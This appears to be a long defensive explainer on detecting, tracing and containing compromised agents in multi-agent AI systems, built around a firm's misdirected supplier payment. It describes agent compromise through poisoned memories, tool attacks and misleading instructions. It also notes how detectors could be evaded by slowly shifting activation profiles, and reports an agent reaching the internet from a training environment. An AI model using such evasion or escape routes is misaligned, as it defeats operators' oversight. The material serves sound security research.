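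A trace can technically cross from one company to another. The firm's software can send the trace's number along with a request, and OpenTelemetry's conventions include a way to do this when an agent calls an outside tool. But the supplier has to accept the number, record its own steps under it and share the result. According to Reid and colleagues, each organisation's logs, identities and monitoring stay within that organisation by default. The supplier may have good reason not to share its logs, which could contain prices and other customers' details. Incompatible products are another obstacle when the two companies buy their agents from different vendors.

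Within a shared framework, the rules can require companies to join their records. Reid and colleagues propose three parts:

- a shared identity system, in which either company can check whom the other's agent represents
- a common log that reveals any later alteration
- a signature from each company on the record of its own agents' actions

A signature commits the supplier to its record, which would matter in a dispute, but it does not prove that the supplier's agent sent the account number in that record. The two companies also have to agree on what the entries mean. If one company uses "authorised" to mean that a manager approved the order, and the other uses it to mean that the buyer's account is valid, their joined records could appear to agree when they don't.

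In an open environment, nobody can require an unknown agent to have an ID, so an agent can cheat a firm and return under another name. Reid and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the technical standards for checkable credentials were mature, but that no widely trusted body issued them to agents. Commercial platforms can give IDs to their own agents, but this leaves out the agents that people run themselves. For comparison, Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt, an organisation whose free certificates helped make encrypted connections to websites nearly universal.

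Withdrawing a credential is difficult too, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept it that it is no longer valid. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

Payments are ahead of most areas in recording what agents do. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can each see that an agent made the purchase. This is possible because a card network can set rules for everyone who uses it, which makes it closer to a shared framework than to the open internet.

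If the firm bought its paper from an unknown agent and paid by bank transfer, it would have no such network to turn to. It could record the offer, the name the agent gave and the checks the firm made before paying. If the money disappeared, the firm could trace it only to an account number and would need the bank or the police to identify the account's owner.

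## Finding the compromised agent

The records of order 5127 show what each agent received and passed on, but someone still has to use them to work out which agent went wrong. Suppose an attacker controlled the purchasing worker and reported account 4477 on purpose, rather than the worker misreading the letter. The firm keeps its $4,800 if it finds the compromised worker before the payment, but if it finds the worker a week later, it can only repair the worker and look for other agents that still hold the account number.

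Anyone trying to detect a compromised agent during a run has only partial evidence and doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Tracing a failure afterward should be easier, because the failure is known and the record is finished, but the best methods still miss the exact step at fault in most long records.

### How detectors use the interaction graph

Most detectors that researchers have published since 2025 follow the same procedure:

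1. **Build the graph.** Software assembles the interaction graph from the logs.
2. **Score the agents or messages.** A small model turns each message into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A second model then rates how suspicious each agent looks.
3. **Trace suspicion along the links.** An agent's score rises if its neighbours also look suspicious. A graph neural network, a type of model that combines each point's data with its neighbours' data, usually does steps 2 and 3 together.
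4. **Decide whom to flag.** The detector flags every agent whose score passes a threshold.

G-Safeguard, the best-known detector of 2025, learned from labelled examples of attacks and cut the outgoing links of the agents it flagged. BlindGuard, from the same year, learned without labelled attacks. GUARDIAN used the order in which messages arrived and removed the agents whose behaviour differed most from the patterns it had learned.

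### INFA-Guard

A detector that sorts agents only into good and bad has no category for an affected agent, such as the payments lead after it accepts the false number. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) let attackers act for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also treated the affected agents. After three rounds, the share of misled agents was higher with the attacker-only defence, by 11% in memory attacks and 30% in attacks through tools.

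INFA-Guard gives each agent two scores, one for being compromised and one for being affected. It calculates both from the agent's latest reply, the change since its previous reply, and the average of all its replies. The change helps distinguish the two because an affected agent starts with sound replies and then shifts, while a compromised agent's replies are unsound from the start.

The detector also uses the network's layout, since an affected agent must have received the false content from a neighbour. If INFA-Guard marks an agent as affected but finds nothing suspicious around it, it clears the agent only if the nearest known attacker is more than two links away and the agent's score is not rising. Otherwise, it flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour.

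At the firm, this rule could trace a path from the payments lead to the coordinator, then to the purchasing lead and the purchasing worker. But the rule can flag the wrong agent if the graph is incomplete. If the payments lead read the number in the shared folder and the graph leaves the folder out, the rule could flag the coordinator or a payments worker, neither of which had ever seen the number.

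After INFA-Guard flags agents, it replaces each compromised one with a copy of the agent that looks least suspicious, and a language model rewrites the replies of affected agents. Zhou and colleagues tested it on quiz and maths questions with misleading instructions, on attacks through tools and on poisoned memories. In randomly linked teams running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, tool attacks misled 67.5% of agents with no defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. On common-sense questions, the figures were 59.3%, 31.7% and 23.3%. On maths questions, G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard tied at 6.7%.

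They also applied the trained detector, unchanged, to larger teams. After three rounds, it reduced the share of misled agents from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents, and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50.

These figures measure the whole defence, not only the detector. GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the replies and was instructed to give the correct answer. Some of the improvement on quiz questions may therefore come from GPT-4o's general knowledge, which would not include a supplier's account number. The results also don't show how often INFA-Guard flagged a sound agent, which the firm would need to know before acting on a flag.

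### PropGuard

The agent that looks most suspicious now may have been misled two rounds ago by one that has since gone quiet. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each agent a separate node in the graph for every round. One kind of arrow connects an agent to itself in the next round, and another connects it to the agents that then used its message.

PropGuard first scores every point using only the agent's reply, which takes little computation, and picks the three most suspicious. A small language model called the inspector then explores the graph from each of these points. It can read an agent's incoming messages, memory and tool results. At each step, it either adds one neighbouring point to the suspicious region or stops. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector on simulated attacks, rewarding it for matching the attack's true path and penalising it slightly for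 each point it added.

Another model then classifies each point in the region as harmful or not. A harmful point that received nothing from any other harmful point counts as a source. PropGuard repairs the sources and reruns the later steps that depended on them.

The test teams followed the same protocol as INFA-Guard's, and the agents again ran on GPT-4o-mini. The tree results are the most relevant to the firm.

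| Attack | No defence | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions, common-sense questions | 50.0% | 25.3% | 18.0% |
| Misleading instructions, general knowledge | 42.3% | 17.7% | 12.0% |
| Misleading instructions, maths | 23.3% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Tools | 48.3% | 20.3% | 8.0% |
| Poisoned memories | 35.0% | 7.3% | 5.7% |

*Share of agents misled after three rounds in a tree layout, from Yan and colleagues.*

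The inspector had trained only on random layouts, so it seems to have learned something general about how attacks spread. Exploration also mattered. In random layouts, attacks on common-sense questions misled 18.3% of agents with the trained inspector, but 27.3% when PropGuard always moved to the highest-scoring neighbour.

In one PropGuard case, an attacker had poisoned some agents' memories, and those agents then misled others. The low-compute scores rated the misled agents as more suspicious than the poisoned ones, and all three agents where the inspection started were innocent. The inspector followed the messages back and found every poisoned agent, but it also flagged one innocent agent, which PropGuard repaired unnecessarily.

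INFA-Guard did much worse here than in its own paper. In random layouts, with the same model and set of tool attacks, Zhou and colleagues reported that 2.1% of agents were misled, while Yan and colleagues measured 17.7%. PropGuard may also do worse when other researchers test it.

The defence also makes its repairs after the fact, since Yan and colleagues let the agents finish three rounds before applying it. Rerunning a discussion can change the group's answer, but rerunning the steps of order 5127 would not bring back the $4,800. The firm would have to run the check before the payments worker contacts the bank.

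### Reading a model's internal activations

Both of these detectors rely on what agents write or receive, so an attacker who writes ordinary-looking messages has a good chance of avoiding them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, published in July, look instead at activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Their system, AcMAS, works as follows:

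1. It records the activations in the model's final layer as an agent finishes each reply, during runs known to be harmless.
2. It scales these lists of numbers to the same length and averages them, which gives a profile of normal work.
3. During a live run, it compares each agent's activations with the profile. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, a standard measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
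4. It flags the agent if the distance is more than 0.12.

AcMAS doesn't need an interaction graph, so agents can work at their own pace, as the firm's agents do. The researchers tested it by compromising up to 40% of the agents with stealthy misleading instructions, manipulated tools and poisoned memories. In their main tests, with agents running on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, AcMAS caught 92% to 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of uncompromised ones.

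G-Safeguard caught 78% to 82% of compromised agents when agents worked in fixed rounds, and wrongly flagged 20% to 26% of the others. When agents worked at their own pace, it caught about half of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged about half of the others, which is no better than tossing a coin for each agent.

The check added about 0.2% to the time the model took to reply. A profile built from 50 harmless runs worked almost as well as one built from 100. AcMAS can also push a flagged agent's activations back towards the profile and have it answer again. With this correction, teams finished 98% of tasks on average, against 83% with G-Safeguard, although a task counted as finished even if its answer was wrong.

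Xu and colleagues report an accuracy above 97% in teams of 8 to 80 agents, but accuracy alone doesn't show that a detector would find the firm's compromised agent. A detector that never flagged anyone would also be about 97% accurate, because it would be right about 30 of the firm's 31 agents.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one of the firm's 31 agents is compromised, and a detector catches 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, which is close to what AcMAS achieved. Checking all 31 agents once produces, on average, 0.95 correct flags and 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false ones. Only 39% of flags (0.95 of 2.45) therefore point to the compromised agent.

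| Compromised agents | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 31 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 1 of 100 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 16% |
| 3 of 100 | 2.85 | 4.85 | 37% |
| 12 of 31 | 11.4 | 0.95 | 92% |

With 100 agents and only one compromised, five flags in six are false. With three compromised, the share of false flags is almost the same as at the firm, because it depends on the proportion of agents that are compromised, not the size of the team. The last row shows why published tests look so much better. Attackers made up three of the eight agents in one of PropGuard's cases and up to 40% in the AcMAS tests, so even a mediocre detector had many real attackers to find.

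Most of the time, the firm probably has no compromised agent, and then every flag is false. With hourly checks, 31 uncompromised agents would produce about 12 false flags in an eight-hour day. If an attacker controlled one agent on one day in a hundred, about one flag in 160 would be correct.

Once the false number has travelled from the purchasing worker to the payments worker, five agents hold it, only one of which is compromised. If the detector flags affected agents as readily as compromised ones, it will flag an average of 4.75 agents that hold the number and 1.3 that don't. So 79% of the flags are on agents that hold the number, but only 16% are on the compromised agent. This is a good reason to separate affected agents from compromised ones, as INFA-Guard does.

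The firm could raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but when Xu and colleagues raised theirs from 0.12 to 0.16, AcMAS missed 15% of compromised agents. Lowering it to 0.08 raised false flags to 12%. For 90% of the firm's flags to be correct, a detector that still caught 95% of compromised agents could wrongly flag only 0.35% of sound agents.

A second check helps more if its errors are independent of the first's. If the firm acts only when two such detectors agree, it gets on average 0.90 correct flags and 0.075 false ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. Running the same detector twice would not do this, because an agent with an unusual job may look abnormal every time. Calling the supplier would be a much better second check.

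Simpler warnings have the same problem. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) watched for signs such as repeated actions and failing tools while three agents answered 165 questions with no attacker involved. Warnings appeared in 56 of the 67 runs that failed. The paper's figures imply that warnings also appeared in 27 of the 98 runs that produced a usable answer.

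Two-thirds of the runs with warnings had failed, but only because failure was so common in this test, at 41% of runs. If 3% of runs had failed, about one in twelve runs with warnings would have been a failure. The warnings came early enough to be useful, since failed runs with warnings used an average of 58% of their tokens after the first one. However, they are a poor guide to whether an answer is true. When the researchers checked 30 of the usable answers, 18 were wrong.

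### What the tests leave out

The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the detector. An attacker who knew how AcMAS works could try to change an agent's behaviour slowly. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates its profile of normal work after each round, giving 30% weight to the latest activations of agents it has not flagged. A compromised agent that stays just under the threshold would shift the profile towards its own activations. Xu and colleagues think this would be hard to do without being flagged, but they leave the question open.

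AcMAS also needs access to the model's activations. A firm has this access when it runs an open model on its own computers, but usually not when it rents a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the firm's teams use several models, each model needs its own profile. A profile can also become outdated when the work changes. Xu and colleagues found that detection got worse in a new domain until they added harmless runs from that domain. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

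INFA-Guard is trained on labelled examples, which for now come from simulated attacks. It must observe at least one round of messages before it can flag an agent, so it would not stop an attack that does its damage with a single message.

A monitor may also miss the same errors as the agents. In PropGuard, GPT-4o-mini both ran the agents and judged which of them were harmful. If an attack contains a falsehood that GPT-4o-mini tends to accept as true, the judge may accept it just as the agents did. Using a different model for the judge would help somewhat, although different models often make the same mistakes.

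The attacks were also easier to recognise than a false account number would be, because most of the test questions had answers that a model could know or work out, so a wrong reply was suspicious. A model couldn't tell from the number 4477 alone that it was false, and the activations of the agents relaying it would probably look normal. AcMAS would have its best chance of detecting the purchasing worker, but only if following an attacker's instructions changed the worker's activations enough.

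### Tracing a failure to its source

Once the supplier complains that it has not been paid, the firm knows that something went wrong and can look for the cause. Researchers call this search failure attribution. The records may be incomplete, and analysis cannot recover a handoff that nobody logged. Even with complete records, the decisive step can be hard to identify, and sometimes there is none.

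Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the field its standard definition of a decisive error in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. A step is a decisive error if correcting it and letting the later steps follow from the correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. For order 5127, changing 4477 to 4471 in the purchasing worker's note would have saved the payment, and so would a phone call from the payments worker. The note is the decisive error because it came first.

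The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Most logs have at most ten steps, but 58 come from a more complex system whose logs run to as many as 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and step. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases, which they settled by discussion.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, and got 53.5% of cases right. It was best at finding the step when it read the log one step at a time, but its 14.2% accuracy was barely better than the 12% or so expected from random guessing. In the longest logs, all methods had accuracy close to zero.

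Across all the failures of the complex system, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most. The firm might therefore learn from a year of failures which agent needs work, even if it can't trust the result for any single failure.

### How far tracing has come since 2025

One improvement was to separate errors that start at a step from errors that pass through it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) does this by checking a step's inputs. If a step received valid inputs and produced a wrong output, the error began there. The payments worker received 4477 and sent money to 4477, so its error came from upstream. The purchasing worker received a letter with 4471 and wrote 4477, so the error began there.

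*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. Its method, EMFA, starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces the information backwards. It then works forward, noting where an error appeared, was passed on, changed or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four suspects, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. EMFA does not test this judgement by rerunning the task, so it may be wrong.

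Newer models have also improved without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs directly to several models released in 2026.

| Method | Long logs: agent | Long logs: exact step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
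| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o (2026) | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 68% | 36% | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 79% | 39% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |

*Accuracy on Who&When without the correct answers for the GPT-4o and EMFA rows, from Zhang and colleagues, Liao and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues.*

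*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the highest accuracy for both kinds of log together. Its method, which first filters out irrelevant parts of the log, names the right agent in 72.3% of cases and finds the exact step in 50.0%. About a year and a half earlier, tracing named the right agent in half of cases and found the exact step in one in seven.

EMFA achieved its gains with the same model that did poorly in 2025, so much of the progress came from a better procedure. The direct results for 2026 models suggest that a stronger model can do about as well without it. Small differences between those models mean little, because their percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, in which each log changes a score by 3.6 points.

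Even with the best of these results, an investigator would blame the wrong agent in about one long log in five and the wrong step in three out of five. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, found that many guesses in the long logs were off by more than 30 steps. Some newer work, such as *CoLFA* (2026), therefore also reports how many guesses fall within five steps of the right one, which may be close enough for a person to find the error.

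The scores may overstate how well the methods work. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that superficial cues can predict the labels in such datasets. In one dataset, a simple classifier that read a single turn at a time matched GPT-4.1. It did better on errors that researchers had inserted and worse on natural ones. The Who&When logs and labels have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

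This problem may affect another of Zheng and colleagues' findings. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of small models processing the logs. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model's activations contain information about the failure that is missing from its answers. That may be true, but the classifier could also have learned the superficial cues from the labelled logs it was trained on.

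Who&When's biggest limitation for a firm looking for an attacker is that it contains only ordinary mistakes, with no agent trying to mislead the investigator. Its logs also cover one task at a time, with one agent acting at each step, whereas the firm's 31 agents work on many orders at once.

### When no single agent is to blame

An investigator should first check whether an agent is at fault at all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a wrong permission, an outdated test or a badly specified task can make a correct action look like an error. It suggests running the same agent again with one part of its environment changed, to see whether the failure comes from the agent or the environment.

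The definition of a decisive error also fails when harm builds up from many actions. Suppose the firm has $50,000 in its account, and each of its five team leads approves a $12,000 purchase, which is within the lead's limit. The total is $60,000, and a payment bounces. Cancelling any one of the purchases would have prevented this, so all five count as decisive. Under the rule, the blame then falls on whichever lead acted first, although that lead did the same as the others.

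If each of the five purchases instead costs $15,000, the total is $75,000. Cancelling any one still leaves the firm $10,000 short, so none of them counts as a cause under the definition.

*DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to cover such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This helps if one lead spent far more than the rest, but here all five spent the same amount. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the single answer with a set of plausible causes, each with a reason. For the bounced payment, a useful set would include the missing check on total spending, which is not a step any agent took.

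The invoice calculation from Destefanis and Aste's tests, where the agents never agreed on when to round, is a real case of this kind. Either way of rounding might have worked if every agent had used it, so replacing one agent would have been a poor fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that when the evidence can't distinguish between the plausible causes, the correct verdict is "unresolved". Most of the tests above don't allow for that answer, since they score a method on whether it names the one agent and step in the label.

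## Stopping the spread and keeping human review workable

Suppose the number of agents holding the false account number doubles each round, starting with the purchasing worker. Four agents hold it after two rounds, 16 after four and all 31 after five. An alarm after the second round therefore leaves far fewer agents to repair than one after the fourth, but only if the firm acts on it quickly. If a round takes ten minutes and the firm spends 20 minutes deciding what to do, 16 agents will hold the false account number by the time it acts.

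Real delays can be longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training environment. At ten minutes a round, two and a half hours is 15 rounds, three times as long as the false number takes to reach the whole firm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Those 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide, which may be most of the delay.

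Xie and colleagues measured how much wrong content had built up by the time someone corrected a team. The average was one round for corrections at the second step, 2.9 rounds at the fourth, and 3.9 at the sixth. The increase is partly a matter of definition, and they did not measure how much harder the later corrections were.

### What each measure changes

In the epidemic model, a failure grows if the spread probability β times the spectral radius ρ of the interaction graph is greater than the recovery rate δ. Each measure lowers β, raises δ, or changes the graph and therefore ρ.

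| Measure | What it changes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Lower β | Agents pass on less in a given time |
| Structured handoffs, outside checks and filters | Lower β | A false claim is less likely to get across |
| Quarantine | Raises δ | An affected agent stops spreading the claim |
| Rollback and memory cleaning | Raise δ | An affected agent loses the claim |
| Hop limits | Shorten routes through the graph | A relayed message stops after a set number of handoffs |
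| Sparser layouts | Lower ρ | Fewer links are left |
| Shutdown that reaches sub-agents | Removes agents from the graph | No forgotten agent goes on working |

Not all of these measures work for every problem. With the earlier illustrative β of 0.05, the shared folder that all 31 agents can read and write has a βρ of 1.5. Since δ, a probability, can't exceed 1, no amount of repair would stop a false entry from spreading at first. The firm has to make agents much less likely to believe what they read in the folder, or remove links. If one agent can write to the folder and the other 30 can only read it, the folder creates 30 arrows in the graph instead of 930. A false entry from that agent would still reach all the others, so the firm would have to guard that agent closely.

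### Limits and checks between agents

A hop limit stops a message after a set number of handoffs. The message that circulated on Microsoft's platform made six handoffs before it returned to the first agent. A limit of four would have ended the loop, though five of the six agents would already have received the message. At the firm, the false account number takes exactly four handoffs, and so does every genuine request from a purchasing worker to a payments worker, so no hop limit can stop one without stopping the other. The software also has to attach the count to the task rather than the text, or the count restarts whenever an agent rewrites a request.

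Rate limits reduce how often an agent can act. Microsoft's platform already had some, but they stopped the circulating message only after all six agents had disclosed private data. Microsoft Research recommends hop limits, rate limits, quarantine and extra steps to slow viral spread, but did not test how well they work. A limit aimed at one risky action may be more useful than a general one. For example, if the firm waited a day before paying any new account, someone would have time to check the number, although the delay itself would not correct it.

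Structured handoffs replace free text with a form whose fields software can check. Reid and colleagues rank them among the most effective technical measures and cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from agents miscoordinating. That figure does not measure how many of those failures forms would prevent. For a change of bank details, the form could require the old number, the new number, the supplier's letter and the name of the person who confirmed the change by phone. Software that checked only the format would accept both 4471 and 4477. An agent could also fill in the name falsely, so the payment software should refuse the form until a person has filled in that field.

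*AgentSys* (2026) describes a way to keep a problem inside one worker. When a checking program rejects an action the worker proposes, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the tool result the worker was reading, and the worker tries again. After a set number of failures, the worker returns a fixed error message to the agent above it, so the attacker's text never reaches that agent. This method suits hidden instructions, but it would not remove a false account number, because that isn't an instruction.

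The firm could also have a second agent read the letter. A different model is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake, but it sometimes will. If the purchasing worker misreads 10 letters in 1,000 and the second model repeats 4 of those misreadings, the check catches 6 errors and 4 wrong numbers still go through. A phone call to the supplier doesn't depend on how any model reads the letter.

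### A filter that tracks claims to their source

The message filter that Xie and colleagues built sits between agents and keeps a record of which claims it has confirmed and where each came from. It works as follows:

1. A model splits each outgoing message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed. It labels a claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if it does neither.
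3. Green claims pass. What happens to yellow ones depends on the mode. "Speed" passes them on with a warning tag, "Balanced" checks those from influential agents, such as ones that summarise or decide, and "Strict" checks them all against a knowledge base.
4. If any claim is red, the filter holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the red claims and lets the rest through.

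The researchers planted false claims in teams built with three software packages, one each for a chain, a mesh and a star.

| Defence | Runs without the false claim in the final product | Runs that also gave a usable product | Tokens per usable product | Seconds per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
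| Filter, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Guard that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard that restricts routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

*From Xie and colleagues.*

The paper's main result is that the filter prevents infection of the final product in at least 89% of runs on average. But in the star, built with LangGraph, the rate fell to 58% for one kind of disguised claim in Speed mode, and to 77% for another kind in all three modes. Strict mode used 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed for a gain of five percentage points. Every mode also added delay, which matters most when agents wait for one another.

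The last two rows of the table support the complaint that filters block useful work. Both guards kept most false claims out, but the teams using them rarely finished with anything usable. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that also found that defences against spread can impair collaboration. The new filter did much better, probably because it could return or remove a single claim and keep the rest of a message.

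Detecting false claims barely helped unless the filter also blocked them. When the researchers switched off blocking, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Runs with detection alone used about 35,000 tokens each, nearly five times as many as undefended runs.

The test tasks were data analysis, logic and general knowledge, where a knowledge base can often show whether a claim is true. At the firm, the result would depend on what the filter had already confirmed. If its record included the supplier's old account, it would label any new number red. That would have stopped the payment on order 5127, but it would also stop every genuine change until someone confirmed the new number. If the record had no account for the supplier, the filter would label 4477 yellow, and Speed mode would let it through with a tag. A wrongly confirmed claim would be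 worse, because the filter would then let every repetition of it through.

### Quarantine

Quarantine cuts an agent off from the others while someone examines it. The draft Agent Status Protocol also has two milder states, "sandboxed" for an agent with reduced permissions and "under review" for one waiting for an operator's decision. Coordinators that read these states can route work around the agent. But the protocol only reports the state, and other software has to enforce it, as Gosmar and colleagues make clear.

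Enforcement is easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues started two copies of a common coding-agent set-up in separate containers, a standard way to keep programs apart on one computer. Using only the agents' ordinary tools, they passed three new test strings from one container to the other over a network that the set-up had connected by default. When they removed the receiving container's network connection, the transfer failed, but the agent there could still work locally. The researchers supplied the address, so the test shows that a route existed but not that an agent would have found it. Similarly, if the firm blocked only the purchasing worker's messages, the worker could still write to the shared folder.

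How much work a quarantine disrupts depends on the agent's position. Quarantining one purchasing worker leaves the firm with four others, but quarantining the purchasing lead cuts all five off from the rest of the firm, and quarantining the coordinator stops every team from passing work to another. If each of the 12 or so false flags a day estimated earlier led to an hour's quarantine, the agents would lose only about 5% of their working hours, but a single false flag on the coordinator could stop all work between teams. For an agent in a central position, it may be better to begin by withdrawing its riskiest permissions.

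An attacker could also use quarantine to get an uncompromised agent cut off. On Microsoft's platform, 42 agents joined in a false accusation, so a rule that quarantined any agent accused by five others might well have removed an innocent one. The firm can let agents report one another but require something stronger for quarantine, such as a log entry that agents cannot alter or a person's decision. This is slower, so when an accusation is true, the failure may spread for another round or two.

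### Rollback and cleaning memory

Rollback returns an agent to a saved state from before the failure. It works only if the saved state is complete and sound. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list what must be restored together: the agent's files, its current context, its session history, its long-term memory and the temporary data that the model's server keeps about text it has already processed. In research they cite on seven families of open models, leftover server data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the data fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open after a rollback.

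A firm should also preserve the evidence before it removes anything harmful. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises quarantining a harmful item and recording what came from it before deleting it, because the repair could erase what investigators need. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service in July, the agents' message board disappeared.

If the firm raised the alarm before paying for order 5127, it could proceed like this:

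1. Hold all payments to the supplier and lock its entry in the shared folder.
2. Quarantine the purchasing worker and save copies of its memory, files and logs.
3. Use the records to list every agent and file that received 4477, including summaries and any supplier list.
4. Remove the number from all of them at the same time, since an agent repaired alone may accept it again from a neighbour.
5. Give each repaired agent a task that depends on the account number, to see which number it uses.
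6. Phone the supplier, enter the confirmed number and release the payment.

Step 3 limits what the remaining steps can do, because the firm can clean only the copies it finds. PropGuard, the detector described earlier, automates part of the process. Yan and colleagues have a model clean the part of the source agent's state through which the attack entered, such as its memory or a tool result. The model then writes a new reply for the later agents to work from. It may consult other agents' replies, but its instructions include a warning that those may be affected too.

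Rerunning a task unchanged may repeat the error, as Shah and Kathrotia note from tests that injected faults into agents' work. A purchasing worker that rereads the same smudged digit may well see a 7 again. Rollback also can't undo a sent email or a bank transfer. According to other work they cite, holding such actions for a check before they take effect has reduced irreversible mistakes.

The firm has little evidence for choosing a realistic value for δ. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, singles out 27 works and finds that none reports how often recovery succeeds, how much an agent loses in the process, or what recovery costs.

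### Shutdown and central control

Stopping one agent may leave others running. If each of the five purchasing workers has started two helpers, shutting down only the purchasing lead leaves 15 agents running without a lead. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent shutting down sends the shutdown signal to every agent it started, and those agents do the same.

A compromised lead might not pass the signal on, so it is safer for the surrounding software to send it. Reid and colleagues also suggest two backups. A time limit makes each agent stop after a set period unless someone renews it, and a cap on the number of agents and the resources they use limits the damage from any that remain. A 30-minute limit would stop the orphaned helpers even if nobody knew they existed.

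OpenAI's Control Room connects every research job that runs a model, so staff can stop a job centrally instead of relying on a chain of signals between agents. This is more direct because an agent can't plan its next step without output from its model.

A central control can also become a single point of failure. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if the system goes down. This prevents anyone from escaping control by disabling it, but a serious fault could halt a great deal of legitimate work. The firm might choose to stop payments when the control fails but let customer service continue. Spreading control over many components avoids one large failure, but Gosmar and colleagues warn that oversight weakens the more a deployment divides up the work of its status server, because no component has an authoritative view of the agents.

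### How much to send to a person

Many of these measures need a person to make the final decision, but the firm's reviewer already receives 1,240 actions an hour and can read only 60. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk level, then tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule an agent. When the load passes the limit, the firm has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

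Triage is a way to choose which requests a person reviews. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and send people any that are irreversible, unusual, uncertain, or likely to have large or external effects. If 2% of the firm's actions qualified, the reviewer would get about 25 an hour, with more than two minutes for each. The rules would have to flag changes to bank details for review, as well as payments. Otherwise the purchasing worker's note would count as harmless internal paperwork, and the reviewer would see only a payment that matched the file.

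Turan's simulation, described earlier, supports sending the reviewer only the riskiest actions, but shows how hard they are to identify. On its deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, the automatic scorer could catch every dangerous action only by also sending the reviewer nearly all the safe ones. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk also disagreed about what was safe. The cautious one passed 45 actions and the pragmatic one passed 87, so the firm would have to set its own standard.

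The choice of agents also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system therefore needed about a quarter less review, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed.

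### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm test its reviewers by putting known bad outputs into the normal stream of requests and counting how many they stop, both under their real workload and with plenty of time. If a reviewer approves one of these outputs, the software must remove it before it takes effect. The firm also needs to plant enough of them to estimate the catch rate well. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

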